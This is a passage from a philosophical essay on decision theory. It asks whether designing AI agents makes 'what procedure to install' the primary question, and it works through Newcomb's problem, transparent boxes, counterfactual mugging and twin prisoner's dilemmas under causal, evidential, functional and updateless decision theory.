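# Whether AI design makes the installer's question the primary question of decision theory

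## Two questions about one agent: what to install and what to do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most philosophers and economists who work on it accept some version of the rule that she should take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by her own standards. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 30% chance of $100 is worth $30 to someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The probabilities depend on which option she takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that one school of decision theorists requires this dependence to be causal, while others allow it to be merely evidential.

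The agent in these theories is traditionally someone already in a situation, with some acts open to her and some facts beyond her reach. The deliberating agent's question is which of those acts she should choose now, given what she knows. People who build artificial agents can ask the installer's question, which is what decision procedure to put into an agent, judging each candidate by how things go if the agent runs it. A decision procedure is a rule or algorithm for getting from beliefs and goals to an act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes the installer's question as the problem of an engineer who wants her creation to collect as much utility as possible over its whole life, and he distinguishes it from the problem of an agent who already faces a choice. Some researchers who work on artificial agents hold that the installer's question comes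 first, or even that it replaces the deliberating agent's question.

For most choices, the two questions have the same answer. If an agent's choices matter only through what they cause, the best procedure to install is one that picks the best act each time. The answers can differ when somebody foresees the choice and acts on the forecast. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, whereas an AI system has source code or model weights that others can copy or inspect.

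### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice under prediction. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, designed it so that two respectable principles of choice would conflict. The figures here come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

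One of Nozick's principles is dominance, under which an agent should choose one act over another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. Dominance favours two-boxing, which yields $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. The other principle is to maximise expected utility, using the probability of each outcome given the act. This principle favours one-boxing, because people who take one box nearly always find $1 million, while people who take both nearly always find $1,000.

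### Three theories of choice

The main theories in the dispute all have the agent maximise expected utility. They differ over what she should imagine changing when she considers one act rather than another.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, which MacDermott and colleagues call the act with the best news value. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of her decision function, a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She chooses the output that would have the best expected results if her function returned it wherever it runs or somebody models it.

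Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three theories in parallel, and in slightly simplified notation their formulas are these:

EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act and s a state of the world, which in Newcomb's problem is either "box B is full" or "box B is empty". P stands for the agent's probabilities, u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when the state is s, and the sum runs over all the states. The formulas differ only in the probability term. In EDT it is the ordinary probability of the state given the act. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It means setting the act to a as if from outside, updating whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaving everything else as it was. Box B is not downstream of the act,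 so its probability of being full does not change. The FDT formula applies the same operation to F, the output of the agent's decision function on her present inputs. Setting F changes her act and anything else that depends on F.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the theories by which correlations between an act and the rest of the world matter to the choice. A causal decision theorist considers only the correlations her act causes. An evidential decision theorist considers all of them. A functional decision theorist also considers non-causal correlations, but only those that run through the algorithm she is using.

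Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation between a past prediction and what an agent's decision function returns today, and they explain it with two calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048, will both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, and the machines may differ in design, but someone who reads one can be nearly certain what the other shows, because both compute the same function. If both machines also happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, since buying one in green would have left the other pink. On this account, a good predictor has something like the second calculator, a model of the agent in the predictor's head, on paper or on a computer that arrives at the choice the agent will make. When an FDT agent imagines her function returning "take both", she imagines the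 predictor's model returning "take both" as well, and therefore an empty box B. This requires no signal backwards in time, and the dependence still holds, though more weakly, when the model is imperfect.

The tie breaks if the predictor relies on something unrelated to how the agent decides. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares hold that a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this should take both boxes, because no output of her decision function would change the forecast.

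Both papers on FDT acknowledge a gap in the theory here. A function's output on a given input is logically necessary, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. No one has a full account of how to reason from such suppositions. In Newcomb's problem, at least, the theory's proponents clearly intend the forecast to vary with the function's output.

Wei Dai proposed a related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Under UDT, the agent follows the policy (a map from observations to acts) that has the highest expected utility according to the beliefs she held before observing anything.

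### The same problem from two positions

Take the installer first, and suppose that she puts a procedure into the agent before the predictor makes her forecast. If the procedure is one that takes a single box, then 99 times in 100 the predictor foresees this and the agent collects $1,000,000; the other time the predictor errs and the agent collects nothing. The average is $990,000. If the procedure is one that takes both boxes, then 99 times in 100 the predictor foresees that, and the agent collects $1,000. In the remaining case the predictor has wrongly filled box B and the agent walks off with $1,001,000. That average is

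0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So the installer prefers the one-boxing procedure by $979,000. She would still prefer it if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. At accuracy q, the one-boxer averages q × $1,000,000 and the two-boxer averages $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000, so the one-boxer averages more whenever q is above 0.5005.

The installer needs no unusual theory to reach this result. A causal decision theorist would calculate the same two averages, because the procedure is installed before the forecast and helps cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that a CDT agent would readily bind herself to taking one box if she had the chance before the forecast.

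Now consider the agent as she stands before the boxes. The predictor has left. Let p be the probability that box B is full, whatever that probability is. If the agent's act has no influence on p, then one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and the difference does not depend on p. David Lewis (1981) defended two-boxing from this position in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He reasoned that whether the million is there is no longer up to him, so taking one box would only leave him $1,000 poorer than taking both. The paper's title comes from the one-boxers' taunt that, if he were right, he ought to be rich.

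One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the payoffs. In *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica and a two-boxer named Chloe argue after playing a version of the game. Erica accepts that she would have gone home with $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the forecast had been, but she still thinks she chose correctly.

We can read both calculations off a single table. Suppose 1,000 agents with each procedure play the game, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

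| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 990 agents get $1,000,000 | 10 agents get $0 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 10 agents get $1,001,000 | 990 agents get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The installer compares whole rows, because her choice of procedure affects how many agents end up in each column. An agent facing the boxes is already in one column, though she cannot tell which, and if she holds that column fixed, she compares the two entries within it. Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each column but $979,000 behind on average, a kind of reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Schwarz notes more generally that whether one theory's followers fare better than another's depends on how one measures success. Here the two measures are the row average and the comparison within a column.

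EDT and FDT, like CDT, address the deliberating agent's question of what to do now. An EDT agent at the boxes treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. Provided she is not already certain what she will choose, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. She therefore calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same figures the installer gets. An FDT agent reaches these figures by supposing different outputs of her decision function. The three theories are rival answers to the deliberating agent's question, but in this problem their followers agree about what to install before the forecast.

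The two questions differ in who is choosing. For an AI system, the installer is a programmer or a company, and the deliberating agent is the system. But one person can hold both positions. Someone who binds herself on Monday to a choice she will face on Friday is in the installer's position on Monday and the agent's on Friday.

The two questions also differ in what is being chosen. An installer chooses a procedure, which will produce acts in every situation where the agent runs it, and which other people may study and respond to. The deliberating agent chooses one act in one situation. (Philosophers draw a related distinction between a decision procedure and a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are right or rational whether or not anyone decides by it.) The difference between choosing a procedure and choosing an act is easy to miss in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem,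 because there is only one decision to make and the procedure "take one box" looks much like the act of taking one box.

The two questions also differ in what is already settled. When the installer chooses, the predictor has not yet filled box B or left it empty, and her choice will influence which happens. When the agent chooses, the contents of the box are already fixed. She may not know what they are, and much of the appeal of one-boxing to an EDT agent comes from that ignorance, because her choice gives her evidence about what the box contains.

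### Transparent boxes

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full.

MacDermott and colleagues explain why the last phrase is needed. Suppose the predictor simply forecast whether the agent would take one box, and the agent followed the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". If the box were full, the predictor would have forecast one-boxing, but she would take both. If it were empty, the predictor would have forecast two-boxing, but she would take one. Every forecast would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is reliable. The contradiction doesn't arise if the predictor instead forecasts how the agent would respond to one particular sight.

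Suppose the agent sees the million in box B. She is then certain to get $1,000,000 if she takes only that box and $1,001,000 if she takes both. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent now does too, because she can see what is in box B, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

The installer's sums hardly change. Her candidates are now rules that say what to do on each sight. One is to take only box B if it is full, and to take the $1,000 if box B turns out to be empty. An agent with this rule averages

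0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent who takes both boxes whatever she sees averages $11,000, as in the opaque version. The extra $10 comes from the rare agent who finds box B empty and, because she can now see this, takes the thousand. A procedure and an act also no longer look alike, because the better procedure contains one instruction for a full box and another for an empty one, and the agent at the boxes carries out only one of them.

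An FDT agent who sees the million still takes only box B. She uses what she sees to identify which output of her decision function she is now settling, namely its output on the input "both full", but she doesn't use it to rule out the possibility that box B is empty. If that output is "take one box", the predictor very likely foresaw it and filled the box. If it is "take both", the predictor very likely left the box empty, and she would see an empty box instead. Assuming that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, her expected payoffs are $990,010 for taking one box when both are full and $11,000 for taking both. These are the same as the installer's figures, although she can see that the box is full.

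| | Opaque box B | Transparent box B, seen full |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | takes both | takes both |
| EDT agent | takes one | takes both |
| FDT agent | takes one | takes one |
| Installer, before the forecast | installs one-boxing | installs one-boxing on seeing it full |

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the FDT agent's choice looks strange. They reply that, in 99 cases out of 100, an agent disposed to take both boxes when she sees the million will never see it. Schwarz considers the agent who does see it. That agent would leave with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while an agent who follows FDT would leave with $1,000,000 in the same situation.

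## The claim that the installer's question comes first

An agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box B would leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Before the forecast, her builder would have wanted her to take one. Anyone who now tells her to take one box owes her a reason why the builder's preference should weigh with her. Some people who work on artificial agents would offer the priority claim, that the installer's question comes first. But a question can come first in several senses, and an argument that it comes first in one sense may do nothing for the others. There are at least four claims to keep apart:

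1. The further-question claim: which procedure to put into an agent is a good question in its own right, alongside the question of what she should do.
2. The urgency claim: for people who build agents, the installer's question is the more pressing of the two in practice.
3. The explanation claim: the answer to the installer's question explains the answer to the other, because an act is rational in virtue of being what the best procedure yields.
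4. The replacement claim: the installer's question takes the other's place, and nothing remains to ask about what the agent should do.

The further-question claim requires only that people sometimes choose procedures, and that the best procedure to install may produce an act that the agent's own theory would reject when the time comes. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal decision theorist who would take two boxes herself would still install a one-boxing procedure before the prediction is made. Even a critic such as Schwarz treats the engineer's problem as real.

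The urgency claim is about where to spend effort, so it depends on facts about the world. For it to be true, somebody must be building agents whose conduct matters. Those agents must meet copies of themselves, or people who can predict them, often enough for the choice among procedures to make a difference. A better theory must also be able to change what the builders do. Whether the claim holds also depends on the person and the time. It may hold for a laboratory about to release an agent but not for someone choosing a pension.

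No such facts would establish the explanation claim. It depends on the transfer step, the inference from "this is the best procedure to install" to "the acts it produces are rational", which the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher have defended in different forms. It also depends on the direction of explanation. When nobody is predicting anyone, a procedure seems good because it picks good acts, as a method of choosing routes is good because it picks short ones. A defender of the explanation claim has to hold instead that acts are rational because the best procedure produces them, even in cases where the two orders of explanation give different results, such as the full transparent box. Agreement about the acts would not be enough. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, for example, keeps the concrete recommendations of theories like FDT and UDT but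 traces them to something like cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory.

Defending the replacement claim requires a reason to think that the deliberating agent's question is confused or idle. An agent deciding what to do about the boxes would then be asking nothing, or asking in other words what her builder should have installed. Although this is the most radical of the four claims, it does not include the explanation claim. If acts are rational because the best procedure yields them, then some acts are rational and others are not, so the deliberating agent's question has an answer, which defenders of the replacement claim must give up.

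### The argument from AI design

Several papers on these theories contain pieces of an argument that starts from the way engineers make artificial agents. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Somebody chooses the decision procedure of an engineered agent.
2. A theory of choice should guide whoever has a choice to make.
3. Once built, the agent will do what its procedure outputs.
4. Therefore the procedure is what a theory of choice should assess.

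The first premise fits an agent whose programmer writes its decision rule by hand, but developers who train a system choose its procedure only indirectly, through data and objectives. The second premise is hard to dispute. Together they imply the further-question claim, that decision theory should have something to offer the installer.

The urgency claim also requires that a great deal depend on the installer's choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue for this using an experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was set to produce an oscillating circuit. On a simulated circuit board it would have evolved one, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude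 that good test results are not enough for a system more capable than its makers, because it may meet situations they never imagined. The makers need to understand why its algorithm would decide well in those situations too, and a mistake at a critical moment could be catastrophic. If Soares and Fallenstein are right about how capable such systems may become, this is a good argument for the urgency claim.

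The premises so far don't count against the deliberating agent's question. The second premise applies to whoever has a choice to make, and the built agent appears to have choices of its own. The argument therefore needs the third premise to show that it has none. According to that premise, an agent bound to do what its procedure outputs has nothing left to decide, so the programmer made all the choices.

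Soares and Fallenstein draw a different conclusion from this situation. They observe that in a deterministic world, a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what other actions the agent "could have taken" and what would have happened if it had. They regard how to construct these alternatives as an unsolved problem, and they keep looking for a way to identify the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a deterministic CDT agent can really take only one act, yet she does well by imagining several and comparing them. They argue that any principled objection to the idea that an FDT agent controls the output of her function would count equally against the idea that a CDT agent controls her act. The same reasoning applies to programmers. If a person makes no choice whenever her act follows from how her mind works, the programmer did not choose a procedure either,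 and the first premise fails along with the claim that the built agent chooses.

A machine could look up a stored response, but an agent that carries out the formula of CDT, EDT or FDT assigns a number to each act open to it and takes the act with the highest number. Installing such a procedure therefore means building something that works on the deliberating agent's question every time it faces a choice.

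The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that a theory of choice should assess procedures among other things, which follows from the first two premises, or that it should assess only procedures, which doesn't. For example, someone choosing between two chess programs can count the games each one wins. That count doesn't settle whether taking the pawn is the best move in a given position, because the program that wins more games may still get that move wrong.

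Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also use chess, but for a different purpose, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place. They point out that in 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as searching and backtracking through a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but without the idea of it, they argue, a programmer would struggle to say why a practical shortcut should work. They want a comparable account of good decisions before anyone builds machines that have to make them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they similarly say that someone who cannot state what finding the best decision means in theory is probably not ready to build rules of thumb for finding it in practice.

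The builders' need makes the work urgent, but they first need to know which act is best for an agent in a given situation. This reverses the order the priority claim suggests. One can accept the urgency claim and still put the deliberating agent's question first in the order of research.

The argument from AI design needs a further premise to establish the explanation claim, namely that an act is rational or irrational because of the procedure that produced it. It needs a different premise to establish the replacement claim, that an act has no rational status of its own to ask about. Neither premise is about AI, and an engineer could know everything about how her agent was made without learning whether either is true.

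### From Dai's algorithm to Yudkowsky's chewing gum

Among the early texts, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that introduced what people later called UDT, has the opening closest to the replacement claim. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data. Dai then asks how the algorithm should choose an output Y, and rules out the answer "run S" because the question is what S should be.

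That is the installer's question, but Dai next asks a different one, about what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other output Z. He treats the world as a program, or a collection of possible programs, that calls S in various places. The algorithm finds every place where its output on X would matter, estimates how things would go for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. His answer to the installer's question is therefore an agent that ranks its own outputs.

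Dai illustrates the algorithm with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided that Omega predicts the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse ends with $100 either way. Dai's algorithm pays when it receives the input "heads", even though the coin has already landed and paying can only cost it money. It never discards the tails branch, because its output on "heads" also affects what Omega predicts there.

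A comment under the post comes closer to the replacement claim than Dai does. It proposes an algorithm whose only instruction is "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and it returns the entry for the input it receives. To decide what to do, such an agent only has to work out what its creator should have installed. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

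The commenter was unsure how the proposal related to Dai's algorithm, and had come to it through a case where the two seemed to conflict. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs must choose once whether to cooperate, without seeing each other's source code. If the designers would defect in such a game themselves, it seems they should program their AIs to defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. So "do what the best installer would have wanted" and "follow UDT" seem to be different instructions.

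Later summaries of UDT still focus on whole agents. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion site where Dai posted, describes the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, as judged by its prior beliefs. Another wording of the entry, GreaterWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes it as the one with the best algorithm. Both wordings rank agents, but they leave open whether a question remains about the acts of an agent with a given policy.

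Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote the FDT paper with Soares, was developing a similar theory at the same time, called timeless decision theory. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) condenses it into one instruction for someone making a choice, which is to choose as though they controlled the logical output of the abstract computation they carry out.

The installer's question enters in a supporting role in Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, where it helps to tell two problems apart. One is Newcomb's problem. The other concerns chewing gum. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and that chewing is good for people with or without it:

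| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that one has the gene, but it lowers the risk whether or not one has it. Most people conclude that one should chew. Many two-boxers think Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since in both problems one act is better whatever the hidden fact is, and they infer that one should also take both boxes.

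Yudkowsky replies by supposing that the agent can make an unbreakable resolution in advance. A CDT agent would resolve before the forecast to take one box, but she would see no point in resolving to avoid gum, because no resolution can change her genes. So a causal decision theorist would herself distinguish the two problems.

Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem differ in what is worth arranging beforehand. A two-boxer can grant this and add that they are alike in what the agent can affect when she chooses, which is what matters to him. The comparison shows that one can consistently chew gum and take one box, and a one-boxer needs this to answer the charge that her reasoning would also have her give up gum. It does not show that an agent who made no resolution should do what would have been worth resolving to do.

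### The programmer and the copy

Soares and Fallenstein raise the two questions about a page apart in MIRI's research agenda. In the part on how to model the world, they ask how well an algorithm would perform if someone implemented it in reality. In the part on decision theory, they ask which action available to a given agent in a given environment is best. They do not say that one question reduces to the other.

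*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* brings the questions closest together in a passage about an agent and its exact copy. The two play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units of utility. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both agents are deterministic and know they are identical, so they will act alike, though neither can influence the other. Soares and Fallenstein consider three people who might face a decision about this game.

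The first is a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying but before the game. She should make it defect, because the other agent will do whatever its unaltered code makes it do, and a defector gets 1 unit more than a cooperator against any fixed choice. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT here.

The second is a programmer writing the algorithm before the copying. Both agents will run whatever she writes. An algorithm that cooperates brings each of them 2, and one that defects brings each of them 1, so she shouldn't write one that follows CDT.

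The third is the agent who is already in the game. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other player cooperating and holds it fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Soares and Fallenstein say that she is mistaken and that anyone facing an opponent guaranteed to act identically does better by cooperating.

Soares and Fallenstein give the agent a reason of her own, which is that the two actions cannot differ. They object to a CDT agent's reasoning because she pictures something impossible when she pictures herself defecting while her copy cooperates. Their argument, if it works at all, would work even if the two agents had come about by chance and nobody had installed anything. Because the passage moves from the second programmer to the agent within a few sentences, a reader could easily take the agent's answer to follow from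 the programmer's, which would be an instance of the explanation claim.

The example of the first programmer also shows that "what to install" has no single answer in this game. The answer depends on whether the programmer acts before the copying, when her choice reaches both agents, or after it, when her choice reaches only one. Someone who wanted to infer the rational act from the best installation would first have to explain which installer's position counts, and why.

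### Wishing FDT on a daughter

The FDT paper gives the fullest defence of these ideas and comes closest to making the explanation claim. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of normative action endorses. They are objecting to philosophers who accept that CDT is rational even though it would have agents give up CDT when they can. If "rational" applies primarily to procedures, an act can be rational only because of the procedure behind it.

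They reason in a similar way about blackmail. In one of their cases a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim and as much to herself, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She is a very good predictor of the victim, and she runs the program only if she predicts payment. Suppose that with probability 0.0009 she wrongly predicts that a victim who would refuse will pay. Someone who would pay always receives the letter and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse loses on average

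0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent" that decides this way. This is an installer's calculation, and the agent acts on it even after she has been unlucky.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim most directly in their discussion of the transparent boxes. They give three arguments for taking only box B when it is full. The first appeals to what an agent would have bound herself to do, and the second to the principle that information should never be expected to harm a rational agent. The third, which they think gives the other two their force, appeals to the utility that agents achieve. They think a parent who favours CDT or EDT should be as delighted as one who favours FDT to learn that a beloved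 daughter follows FDT, since people who follow FDT are more successful in getting what they want. It would be strange, they argue, if the correct account of rationality were a different theory whose followers do worse. Parents would then have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children came to believe the correct theory and did worse.

The first half of this argument answers the installer's question from the position of someone who can hope that an agent has a certain decision theory but can't install it. A causal decision theorist can accept this half, provided that the daughter forms her habits of choice before the predictors study her and that FDT agents do better, which depends on how success is measured and which problems they meet. The second half is the transfer step, and its only support is the word "strange".

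We sometimes accept a gap between what is rational and what is rewarded, strange as it seems. Suppose that patients who overrate their chances of recovery recover more often. A mother would be glad to hear that her sick daughter overrates hers, and she might well hide the statistics, but she would not conclude that her daughter's belief fits the evidence. A defender of FDT can fairly answer that such a gap is harder to tolerate in choice than in belief, because beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas choices are supposed to get us what we want. This narrows the disagreement, since a two-boxer also thinks that choices should get us what we want. He thinks that taking both boxes does this, because the million is either there or not.

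The daughter passage can be read as asserting more or less of the priority claim. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as holding that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. On that reading, they hold the explanation claim or something very near it. Most of their words also fit a weaker reading, on which FDT's success is a reason to believe the theory but not what makes its verdicts true. They say that utility has primacy and that FDT's success in achieving it is the reason they believe FDT to be a more useful and general theory. Similarly, a weather model's good record is a reason to trust its forecasts, but the record doesn't make those forecasts true.

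Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of unfair problems fits the weaker reading. They imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if she predicts that the agent follows EDT. An installer who expected her agent to meet this mind reader, and little else, would install EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares set such problems aside because punishing agents for using a particular theory hardly shows which theory is better for making decisions. If their only question were what to install, they would have no reason to exclude any problem the agent might face.

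The replacement claim doesn't follow from either reading. The daughter argument's conclusion is about the correct theory of rationality, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to use that conclusion to tell someone looking at two full boxes which to take.

### How a theory can rank acts by supposing outputs

In note 29 of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that FDT, like CDT and EDT, tells the agent "which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have". They add that FDT reaches its recommendation by considering interventions on the agent's algorithm. In the main text they summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

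The note and the slogan are consistent, though they can seem to conflict. The options an agent chooses between are distinct from what she varies in her imagination to compare them. In the earlier game against her copy, an FDT agent's options are to cooperate and to defect. To evaluate cooperating, she supposes that her algorithm, given her present situation, returns "cooperate". Her copy runs the same algorithm, so it cooperates too, and she gets 2. To evaluate defecting, she supposes that the algorithm returns "defect". The copy then defects as well, and she gets 1. She concludes that she should cooperate.

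She never considers having a different algorithm, only the same algorithm giving a different output. A CDT agent has the same two options, but she supposes that her own act changes while her copy's stays the same. The two theories disagree about what would happen if she cooperated, but on both of them the question is whether to cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe and reject FDT′, a variant of FDT in which the agent chooses among algorithms. She works out how well she would do with each of a set of candidate decision functions, then acts as the best of them would. In effect, she asks herself the installer's question in the middle of a choice. The variant looks attractive because it seems to avoid FDT's worst difficulty, that the agent must suppose a mathematical falsehood, since she can suppose without contradiction that she had a different function.

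The advantage disappears in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has made a forecast about d, the function the agent actually has. If the agent imagines having another function, f, and leaves the forecast alone, the forecast is no longer connected to what she imagines doing. To restore the connection, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts it as though it behaved like f. This brings back the impossible supposition that the variant was meant to avoid.

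A real installer doesn't have this trouble. If she puts f into the agent before the predictor arrives, the predictor studies f, and she can work out the result by ordinary causal reasoning. She can choose a different function, while the agent at the boxes can only suppose one, and making sense of that supposition is as hard as making sense of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares drop FDT′ because it gains nothing, and they do not argue that an agent would be wrong to ask FDT′'s question. Their decision to drop it is stronger evidence about what FDT is than about which question they think comes first.

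Note 29 needs two qualifications. It appears in a paper by Levinstein and Soares, so it isn't a statement by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in their notes that in the version of FDT they prefer, the agent compares policies, which map observations to acts, and then looks up the act that the chosen policy assigns to what she has observed. A policy is much closer than a single act to what an installer chooses. But the agent still works out the policy in order to decide how to act on her observation, so even this version ends by answering the deliberating agent's question.

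FDT is a rival answer to the old question, so its authors do not make the replacement claim merely by talking about algorithms. They argue for FDT partly from how well its followers do, and so rely on something like the explanation claim, at least as a guide to which theory is true.

### Parents, teachers and programmers

The argument about the beloved daughter concerns a human being and does not depend on machines. Parents and teachers have always influenced how other people decide. A father who brings up his son to keep promises, even when breaking them would benefit him, because people will then trust him, has answered an installer's question. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss human choices before AI in the conclusion of the FDT paper. In one example, ten people will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, they stay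 at home, unless they are already convinced that the other nine will vote. In a group of FDT agents, each recognises that the others are reasoning as she is, and each votes. Another example concerns a person who wants to get fit but dislikes every visit to the gym.

AI gives an installer more control. A parent can encourage a habit and hope that it lasts, but can't program a child. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a decision theory's formula can be read as a constraint on how an agent evaluates her options, as advice on how to think about them, or as a step-by-step procedure that someone could in principle program into a machine. If a machine is programmed this way, the same formula might serve both as the standard for judging its acts and as the code that produces them, which makes the two uses easy to confuse.

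AI also makes the disputed situations more realistic. No person has the kind of exact twin these problems require, but a program can have thousands. Programs are also often easier to predict than people, and their programmers may be best placed to predict them. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can foresee with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose that the programmers cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. With the payoffs given earlier, systems that cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while systems that defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating systems do better whenever the accuracy is above 75%. The programmers are both installer and predictor, as parents are with their children, but they predict far more accurately than parents do.

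All of this supports the urgency claim, because choosing a procedure well matters more when its installer controls it more closely, more copies of it run, and more people can predict it. But none of it supplies the premises that the explanation and replacement claims were missing. Suppose a mother could write her daughter's decision procedure in full, as a programmer could, before the predictor makes its prediction. She would have her daughter one-box even on seeing that both boxes are full. The daughter later faces two full boxes. If it is rational for her to leave $1,000 behind because one-boxing was the best thing to install, it would be rational even if her mother could only have hoped for a one-boxing daughter. If that reason is not enough, her mother's greater control doesn't help.

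We can be certain what an agent will do and still ask whether she should do it. An agent whose programmer has given her CDT will certainly take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she chooses wrongly. So complete control doesn't make a difference just because it leaves no doubt about what the daughter will do.

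## The objection that this changes the subject

A two-boxer can agree that a builder should install one-boxing before the forecast and still object that this changes the subject. His claim was about which act is rational for someone already standing in front of the boxes, and the reply is about which kind of agent gets rich. MacAskill, Schwarz and the philosopher James Joyce have each made a version of this objection. MacAskill directs his at FDT itself, which he thinks is not a rival to CDT if it ranks procedures. Joyce and Schwarz object to inferring what an agent should choose from how well a kind of agent fares. A defender of FDT might answer one of these objections without answering the other.

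### Judging moves and judging ways of playing

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill draws on moral philosophy. He calls the kind of thing a theory evaluates its "evaluative focal point". This is usually acts, but people also evaluate characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs and sets of rules. An act utilitarian evaluates only acts, while other philosophers evaluate several kinds of thing at once.

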